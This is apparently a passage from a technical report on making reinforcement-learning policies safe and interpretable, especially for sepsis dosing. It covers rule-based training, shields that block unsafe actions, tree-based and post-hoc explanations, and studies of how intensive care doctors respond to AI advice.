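The rules beat extra training in all 11 tasks, although the gain at the intersection was tiny. It is less clear that the human knowledge caused these gains. As a control, Tappler and colleagues generated random rules that resembled the mined ones but used no symmetries. In three of the five driving tasks, the random rules exposed weaknesses more often than the symmetries did. In motorway driving, 14% of the random rule sets improved the score significantly, compared with 5% of the symmetry-based sets, which is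 about the rate a 5% significance threshold could produce by chance alone. In Pac-Man, the symmetries worked far better than random rules, probably because turning a maze by 90 degrees leaves the right move the same relative to the walls, whereas left and right are less interchangeable on a road.

LEGIBLE also can't serve as a safety mechanism in its present form. If the rules require exactly one action, the agent takes it, even when there is another rule to avoid it. The third step runs the policy with untested rules, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

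### How far these methods meet the four needs

Adding human knowledge to training helps most when data is scarce or situations are rare. For example, doctors can tell an agent about a drug reaction that is too rare for it to learn by trial and error. However, they can only do this for dangers they have thought of. The evidence that rules reduce the number of trials an agent needs also comes from small games.

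Most of these methods do little to help a reviewer inspect a policy before it is used. The reviewer can read the rules that went into training, but they describe what the designers wanted, not what the network learned. LEGIBLE is more useful here because its rules come from the policy itself, although they cover only some situations. A doctor at the bedside gains even less from most of these methods, because when a network trained with a guideline in its loss picks a dose, the doctor can only guess that the guideline is the reason.

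Using knowledge only in training can be most misleading when that knowledge rules out dangerous actions. In the grid with traps, the safety rule kept the agent out of the traps, so the agent never received the penalty of 600 for falling in. The network was therefore never trained to assign a low Q-value to stepping into a trap. If someone removed the rule after training because the agent had a perfect safety record, the agent might walk into one. A hospital that wants such a rule to hold on the ward has to keep running it there, separately from the network.

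## Can rules block dangerous actions while the policy stays opaque?

A shield can keep enforcing a safety rule after training without access to the network's weights. In many simulations, shields have prevented most or all violations, even when nobody could interpret the network. But they rely on their designers' description of the world, which is much harder to write for a patient than for a game.

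### A water tank that must not overflow

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of an agent that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to use as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

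To build the shield, the designers first write a safety specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Part of the tank's specification is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

The first line forbids the tank to run dry or overflow. The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. The same notation can express traffic rules, such as never passing a red light.

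The designers also supply an abstract model of the environment, which leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety. The tank's model contains the water level, the valve and the range of possible flows, but not the energy consumption, which the agent has to learn.

The algorithm then treats the problem as a game against an environment that does the worst the model permits. It marks the forbidden states, then repeatedly marks any state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state. When no more states can be marked, the allowed actions are those that keep the agent out of marked states whatever the environment does. The tank's game has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second.

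Anyone can check the answer by hand. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, at most 3 × 2 = 6 litres can flow in before the valve may close again, bringing the level to 99. At 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. After the agent closes the valve, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may reopen, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or more. A rule based only on the current level would react too late.

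A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any forbidden choice with an allowed action, so engineers can add a post-shield to a policy that is already trained. The policy may still prefer forbidden actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say a post-shield must stay on after training.

In their simulated driving task, a DQN agent without a shield still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting learning performance. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four domains and often learned faster. The conditions were favourable because the shields read the state directly from the simulator.

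An agent can score highly and still act unsafely. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available deep RL agents violated most of them. A shield that used the game's emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer overall.

### From certainty to acceptable risk

A worst-case shield is useless when every action carries some risk. It would block almost every drug, because almost any drug can cause a fatal reaction in someone. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model of how likely each outcome is, and blocks an action only if the risk is too high.

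Let risk(s, h) be the probability of reaching a forbidden state within h steps from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible. A forbidden state has a risk of 1, and any other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain. The risk of taking action a is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of each. The risk of a state is the lowest risk of any action available there, so a computer can start at h = 0 and work upwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold that the designers choose.

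Suppose a car is approaching a slower one and the threshold is 0.01. Keeping speed and braking can each lead to one risky state, and their other outcomes carry no risk.

| Action | Chance of the risky state | Risk in that state | Risk of the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | blocked |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | allowed |

The figure of 0.3 assumes that the car does everything right afterwards. The agent may not, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, each offering a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The designers want the total chance of disaster to be at most 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could still choose only harmless actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action each time has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of disaster,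 or about 34%.

By the same arithmetic, a dosing agent that took a 1% risk of harm at each of 20 steps would harm about 18% of patients. A reviewer who sees a 1% threshold therefore needs to know whether it applies to each decision or to the whole treatment. Designers can make a shield track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues say such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

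*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action instead of a fixed threshold. With the parameter δ set to 0.5, for instance, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, even when every option is bad.

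They tested the method on Pac-Man. They first estimated how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. They then built a model that left out the dots Pac-Man eats, because the dots don't affect safety. For a typical maze, this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead. The win rates are for 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute shield |
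|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, although the shield still improved the scores. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more positions made little difference, so a shield may not need to cover the whole environment if the dangerous places are known.

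A very strict threshold can reduce performance. In a drone simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield that permitted no risk forced the drone to fly all the way round a building. Agents with thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

### When the sensors are uncertain

The shields described so far work only when the state is known, but a car has to infer its state from its cameras. If a vision network puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at 80%, a yes-or-no shield has to round this to "yes". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) keep the probability by writing the safety rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities.

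In their example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. With an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and braking is completely safe. The new probability of accelerating is

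(0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.22

This cuts the chance of a crash from 36% to about 16% but does not rule one out. Like DERRL's weighted rules, the shield makes some actions less likely but does not forbid them, unless their probability of being safe is exactly zero.

The calculation is also differentiable (small changes in the network's outputs change the result smoothly), so training can adjust the network through the shield. An extra term in the loss penalises the network when the shielded policy is still likely to act unsafely. The network can learn from this that an action is dangerous without taking it, which it can't do when a shield only removes the action.

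Yang and colleagues tested the method on two games about collecting stars near fires and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, it led to about 51% fewer violations than PPO without a shield and 25% fewer than a yes-or-no shield, and it earned slightly more reward. The sensors were more than 99% accurate, so this was a fairly mild test of how the method handles uncertainty.

In car racing, the yes-or-no shield led to 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't capture the car's momentum. A shield can therefore increase violations if it omits something important.

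Looking further ahead reduces violations, but the safety program quickly becomes larger and slower to evaluate. In the Pac-Man-like game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. At four steps, the compiled program had 373,676 elements instead of 116, and evaluating it took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this problem by learning to estimate long-term safety. Their agent chooses whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and a second network estimates the probability that every step of the manoeuvre will be safe. They tested it on a simulated city map where the vehicle sometimes repeats its last move, as if carried by momentum. The agent committed 98% fewer violations than with a one-step logic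 shield when the second network had learned in advance, and 75% fewer when that network learned during training. The tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors. However, because a neural network estimates which manoeuvres are safe, part of the shield is as opaque as the policy, and nobody has proved that the estimates are right.

### Making the shield readable

Even a shield without a neural network can be unreadable. One that Rieder and colleagues computed for a simulated three-lane motorway is a table with 232,216 entries. They describe such tables with small decision trees, starting from four categories of state:

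- *safe*, if the risk of every action is within the threshold
- *critical*, if some actions are within the threshold and others are above it
- *dangerous*, if every action is above the threshold but no violation has happened yet
- *unsafe*, if a violation has already happened.

Whether a state counts as safe depends on the risk threshold someone chooses. The car in the earlier example is in a critical state at a threshold of 0.01. At 0.05, both actions would pass and the state would count as safe. At 0.001, neither would pass, so the state would be dangerous and the shield would allow only braking, the less risky action.

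The explanations have three levels. In the researchers' example, a car is at position 3 on a road, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car isn't allowed to keep its speed.

1. The first tree sorts all states into the four categories. This state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A second tree covers only the states that ended up in the same leaf of the first tree, and gives the allowed actions. Here braking is the only one, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
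3. A third tree shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent then acts as safely as possible. If the car keeps its speed it will be at position 5, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps.

The third tree lists the most probable routes to harm until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, for example, the routes into a hole after a step north had a combined probability of 0.08, just above the threshold of 0.075.

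The first two levels reproduce the shield exactly. This is a real advantage over the readable copies of networks described earlier, since an operator never has to wonder whether the tree and the shield disagree. The trees are also much smaller than the tables (sizes in nodes):

| Scenario | Table entries | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
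| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. Splitting that tree into levels helps a lot when the car can change speed, but hardly at all when it can't. Some trees are larger than the averages suggest, including one with 81 nodes in the two-lane scenario. The paper's appendix gives somewhat different sizes for the largest shield: just under 70 nodes for level 1 and an average of 36 for level 2.

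Small trees also depend on good predicates, which people have to supply. The motorway trees use quantities such as the distance that would remain if the car braked now. Rieder and colleagues say that one more such predicate would shrink their largest tree drastically, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measured explainability only by counting nodes and have not yet tested whether the trees help anyone. The trees also explain only the shield, so an operator can find out why the car was not allowed to keep its speed, but not why the network chose to brake instead of changing lanes when both were allowed.

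### Guarantees about a model

Rieder and colleagues set the motorway shield's threshold to zero, so it should have prevented every crash. In the three-lane scenario with variable speed, the shielded car still crashed a few times during training because the model didn't match the simulator exactly.

The safety guarantee from the algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues holds only while its model of the environment is correct, because the algorithm solves a game in which any event that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent. For example, if the model of a water tank rules out an inflow of 3 litres a second and that inflow occurs, the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers could at least use such events as an alarm, since each one proves that the model is wrong. They would get no alarm for a danger missing from the specification, or for a pedestrian the vision network failed to detect.

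Several methods from 2026 make the model easier to obtain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it from samples of every action in every state and allows for estimation error at a stated level of confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps improving the model during training and by default makes pessimistic assumptions about what it has not yet learned. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), users of a set of grid games don't have to write or inspect the model. These methods are useful for tasks that have a simulator. In a hospital, however, nobody may test every dose in every state, and the model is the part that reviewers would most want to inspect.

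The number of states is another obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states. If a sepsis model divided each of the 33 changing features in Sun and Tang's data into just five levels, it would have 5³³ states, or about 10²³. Designers could leave out many features, but they would first have to know which ones don't affect safety. The patient's true condition is also hidden, which makes the calculation harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, which covers such partly observed environments, notes that an exact solution can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, although modern solvers often do much better in practice.

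### What a hospital could shield

Some medical rules avoid most of these problems because they depend only on the chart and the proposed dose. A shield can enforce "no penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy" without a model of how the patient will respond. A pharmacist can read the rule and update it without retraining the network. For known dangers like this, a shield is the most dependable of the remedies so far, provided the chart is correct.

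Rules about consequences are much harder. To keep the chance of fluid overload over the next day below 1%, a shield needs the probability that each dose will cause it in each type of patient. Those probabilities would come from the same records that contained too little data for the policy to learn from.

Medicine also lacks a good equivalent of braking. When every other option is too risky, a car can slow down and a drone can land. But a patient in shock with a failing heart may be harmed by a large dose of fluid or by none, so the sensible fallback is to hand the decision to a doctor.

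A shield helps much less with inspection. Reviewers can examine the specification and, with trees like those of Rieder and colleagues, the list of blocked actions, but not the policy that chooses among the remaining actions. A shielded network could still rely on the number of blood tests a doctor ordered and recommend poor doses that the shield permits. The doctor could learn why the system blocked a dose but not why it recommended another.

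In rare situations, a shield's benefit depends on whether people already know the danger. If they know about a rare drug reaction, a shield can protect even the first patient prone to it whom the system treats. But after the shield rules out the harmful drug, the network still has to choose a treatment for a patient unlike almost any in its data.

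## Do explanations added after training help the people who need them?

A shield does not give doctors a reason for the doses the network recommends. Researchers have developed many post-hoc explanation methods to provide one. These methods don't change the trained policy, so they can't stop a dangerous dose or make up for missing data. At best, they help a reviewer inspect the policy or a doctor decide whether to follow it. So far they have given developers some useful leads, but experiments with intensive care doctors have not shown that they improve decisions.

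### Explaining one decision or a whole policy

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they cover a single action, a sequence of steps or the whole policy. Three common methods explain a single action, such as giving a high dose of vasopressors to a patient with sepsis.

*Feature importance* ranks the inputs by how much they affect the output. One way to calculate it is to change one input at a time and record how much the Q-value changes. If replacing the patient's blood pressure with an average value lowers the Q-value of the dose by 12 points, and replacing age with an average value lowers it by 1, blood pressure ranks above age. For an agent that works from images, the result is a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the image.

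*Q-value comparison* compares the network's estimated value for the recommended action with its estimates for the alternatives. Suppose survival earns a reward of 100, and the Q-values are 83 for the recommended dose, 82 for a slightly lower one and 60 for no vasopressor. The first two options score almost the same, and the third scores much lower. The network uses these values to choose the dose, but they can be badly wrong for doses that rarely appear in the records.

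*Reward decomposition* splits the reward into parts and estimates a Q-value for each part. Suppose designers reward survival and penalise kidney damage:

| Dose | Survival | Kidney damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | −15 | 65 |
| Low | 72 | −3 | 69 |

The agent picks the low dose, and the breakdown shows that it did so because of the kidney penalty. Sun and Tang's reward depends only on survival, so it couldn't be broken down this way.

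Other methods cover the whole policy. A *policy summary* shows what the agent does in a few important situations, such as those where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. For a driving policy, the summary might be a dozen clips of near-collisions instead of hours of footage from an empty road.

Researchers can also induce rules from an agent's behaviour. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, record what a trained agent does and translate each situation into predicates that they have chosen by hand. Each example contains the predicates that were true, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. For an agent that moves shelves around a simulated warehouse, one of the rules was

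forward ← carrying nothing, wanted shelf at most one cell to the north

Unlike a distilled tree, which a hospital could run in place of the network, these rules only describe what the network did, so it matters how well they fit. The researchers measure this with an *activation rate*, the share of the agent's uses of an action that the rules account for. In a driving simulation, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping the same speed, which the agent did in many different situations. But a high rate alone doesn't show that a rule is accurate. A rule that always called for speeding up would score 100%, because the measure ignores the times when the agent braked instead.

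### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

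An explanation can also predict the model's output perfectly while giving the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have used only those. An imitation of the Pong network could have been wrong in the same way, by predicting the network's moves from the ball's position when the network actually followed the opponent's paddle.

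A third problem is that explanations can leave out too much. In Rudin's example, an image classifier's saliency maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses that part.

The argument that explanations must be wrong works well against simplified imitations of a network, but less well against Q-value comparison, which reports numbers that the network actually computed. However, a doctor who learns that one dose has a value of 83 and another 60 still doesn't know why the first value is higher.

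Rudin's alternative also assumes that an interpretable model can perform well enough. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that being able to interpret the results led to larger improvements. But that was a prediction task with meaningful inputs. In RL, short rule lists lost a lot of performance on some tasks, such as cart-pole and LunarLander, so choosing an interpretable model is not always as easy.

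### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the ball can reach the top rows through a tunnel in the wall. Deep RL agents are known for appearing to aim at such tunnels. A saliency map seemed to confirm that they do, because the tunnel was one of its brightest areas.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reasoned that if the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stay bright on the saliency map wherever it was. They mirrored the bricks, first alone and then with the ball and paddle, but the bright area did not move with the tunnel either time. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so the map was poor evidence that the agent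 was aiming at tunnels.

They ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In the maps, the on-screen score was often as bright as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. The second test examined whether the agent paid more attention to enemies as they came closer. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on how bright they were in the maps.

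These failures occur partly because a saliency method usually blurs or covers part of the picture, producing a screen that the game could never show. The network's reaction to such a screen may reveal little about how it treats real objects.

Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had any other evidence. The experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, but the review suggests that the mistake they exposed was common at the time.

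The maps still had some use. Few people would have guessed that an agent was relying on the displayed score, but a map highlighted it, and changing the score confirmed that it mattered. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to explore what an agent might be doing, and experiments to check.

### Can a partial account help with debugging?

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The Amidar result supports the first claim, at least for developers, who have time to test a suspicion and lose little if it is wrong.

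But people first have to suspect the right thing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in Ms. Pac-Man: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

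| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecast mainly helped them spot the agent that was trying to die, because only that agent had negative rewards. Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

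The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and, unlike developers, couldn't run the agent to check their guesses. But their task was easier than finding an unknown fault, because one of the four answers had to be right. The best method showed people what the agent went on to do, which may be more useful for debugging than showing what influenced its next move.

### Adding estimates of risk

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL* (2025), developed a method aimed specifically at safety. It takes a finished policy and trains two additional networks, one to estimate the future reward of each action and the other to estimate the risk of breaking a safety constraint. It then draws a graph in which each node is a group of similar states, labeled with an English description and its estimated reward and risk, and each arrow is an action. If the agent has a separate backup policy for dangerous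 situations, the arrows also show which of the two policies usually chooses the action.

The researchers tested the graphs with 270 people, using an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker sometimes forced the agent to take harmful actions. Participants had to predict what the agent would do in a risky state, explain why, and judge whether it would reach the goal safely. These are the shares of correct answers:

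| Explanation | Unprotected agents | Protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of reward and risk only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (graph with estimates) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with the estimates, as xSRL does, is the most effective. The evidence for this is thin, because adding the estimates made no difference for the unprotected agents, where understanding the danger matters most. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, an average of 81% were right with xSRL and 84% with the graph alone. All participants watched videos, but every group also saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show how well people would have done with the videos alone.

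The graphs themselves were often inaccurate. They correctly predicted 63% of the actions of an agent that was not under attack, but only 32% to 34% of the actions of the protected agents, so someone who understood a graph perfectly could still be wrong about what the agent would do.

The risk estimates were more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues used them to find the states where the agent was most vulnerable. Attacking the agent in half of those states reduced its safety by about 72%. They also had a backup policy take over whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold, which made the agent considerably safer without retraining. This backup system is a learned shield, though, and would work even if nobody read the graph.

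### What 86 doctors did with an explanation

A doctor at the bedside has no time to run experiments on a policy. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether a simple explanation affects what intensive care doctors prescribe. They recruited 86 doctors, from trainees to consultants, and gave each 16 sepsis cases from a set of 24. The doctors read each case on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor.

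Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, a recommendation from the AI Clinician, and the same kind of recommendation with a list of the features that had influenced it most. The researchers measured how far the doses differed from those that doctors gave the same patients without advice.

| What the doctors saw | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
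|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI advice had a statistically significant effect, but adding the explanation didn't increase it. Doctors also took about as long with the explanation as without any advice, around 83 seconds per patient. They rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who found them useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Several doctors said the listed features didn't make physiological sense.

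The study measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it led to better treatment. A good explanation should make doctors more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. These two effects might cancel out, leaving the average change in dose the same as with no explanation. The study therefore shows that this explanation didn't make the advice more persuasive, but not whether it helped doctors judge the advice.

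Nagendran and colleagues also point out that feature importance is one of the simplest kinds of explanation. The advice alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The doctors also had only a written case, so they couldn't examine the patient or see how a treatment was working.

### Where doctors looked when the advice was dangerous

The same team then tested directly whether doctors use explanations to catch bad advice (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, physicians examined six patients and chose doses for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, and the physicians could change their doses.

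The researchers had invented the recommendations, and some were dangerously high or low. Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation: a Q-value comparison, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three most influential training examples. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

The 19 physicians with usable recordings looked at the AI screen much more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) compared with 704 for safe advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to tell whether it was real. The physicians rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

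Doctors can also look at an explanation without using it. If the screen recommends a huge dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, a doctor can reject it without reading further. Explanations might matter more when the advice is less obviously wrong, but the study didn't test this. It also showed all four explanations together, so we can't tell whether one of them would have worked better alone.

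*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 38 physicians in its simulation said they would stop the AI from automatically giving its dose for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. These results are reassuring about the physicians, but they don't show whether the explanations helped, because no group saw the advice without them. If nobody had consulted a colleague, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, even with four explanations on the screen.

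### Simpler advice may help more

The most relevant later study varied the form of the advice instead of adding explanations. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The advice came from a model that finds similar past patients and compares their death rates under different treatments, not from an RL policy. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The table shows how often physicians chose a top-rated treatment, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

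| Advice | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, but physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They often treated a poor recommendation as a starting point and chose something close to it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient.

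The list of options to avoid resembles what a shield could show a doctor. Many physicians who saw it said they would rather know what to do. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. A shield that wrongly blocks a good treatment could therefore do harm even if doctors can overrule it.

These results suggest that a doctor with five minutes may gain more from one clear recommendation than from extra material to interpret. But Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test whether this holds for explanations, and the experts' ratings are only a proxy for patient survival.

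Evidence from outside medicine is no more encouraging. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played a game with an AI partner. Those who received spoken or written explanations scored an average of 114 points, compared with 125 for those who didn't. The group that received explanations improved faster from one session to the next, but either difference could be due to chance.

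Some researchers still judge explanations mainly by asking people whether they like them. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, reports high ratings for how understandable and satisfying its explanations are. Such ratings did not predict accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study or behaviour in either experiment with doctors, so they are weak evidence that an explanation works.

### Reasoning written by language models

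Language models can write explanations that look much more like a colleague's. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system where an RL policy recommends a treatment and a language model justifies it using the patient's situation and expert knowledge. This is still a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies especially strongly because the language model could cite the right guideline even if the policy had relied on the number of blood tests.

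Developers also use RL to train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model recommended a dose, the reasoning would be part of how it chose the dose, because each word it produces depends on the words before it. A doctor could read the reasoning without special training and object to a particular step. But if the reward depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly encourage the model to describe accurately how it reached that answer. The model can also do part of the work without writing it down, so the text may leave out what determined the dose.

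Reviewers can test a model's written reasoning by editing the patient's record, as they could with any dosing policy. They can also edit a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the dose stays the same when the stated reason no longer holds, that reason probably didn't determine the dose.

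## What happened when reinforcement learning was tried in medicine?

Researchers have trained many RL policies on hospital records, but few have influenced a patient's treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare from the past decade. Three tested their policy in a trial with people, two used simulated patients, and 45 relied entirely on past records. Sepsis is the most studied case, and many of the problems there had little to do with neural networks.

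### A table built from old records

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018, is often cited as an example of deep RL in medicine, but the original was not a neural network. It was a table. Its developers built it from past intensive care records in roughly four steps:

1. They cut each patient's stay into four-hour windows and described each window by 48 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
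2. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group became a state.
3. For each state and each of 25 doses, they counted which states patients moved to next. If doctors gave a certain dose 40 times in one state and 10 of those patients moved to another particular state, the estimated probability of that move was 0.25.
4. An algorithm called policy iteration worked out how much reward to expect from each state, switched to the dose with the best prospects, and repeated this until no dose changed. Patients who were alive after 90 days earned a positive reward, and those who had died earned a negative one.

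The resulting policy is a list with one recommended dose per state. Anyone can look up a recommendation and trace it to the counts behind it, which is impossible with the three-layer network that Sun and Tang later trained. But a doctor would still struggle to say what the patients in a given state have in common, because the clustering used 48 features. In the terms used earlier, the policy is easy to simulate, but its inputs are hard to understand.

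On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its policy had a higher expected return than the doctors' policy. In records from other hospitals, they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

That last result could arise even if the policy's advice were useless. A patient who is recovering needs little treatment, so the doctor and the policy are likely to agree on a low dose, and the patient is likely to survive. Very sick patients receive a wide range of doses, so the doctor and the policy disagree more often about those who die. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients helps, but it can't fully account for the unrecorded information that doctors also act on.

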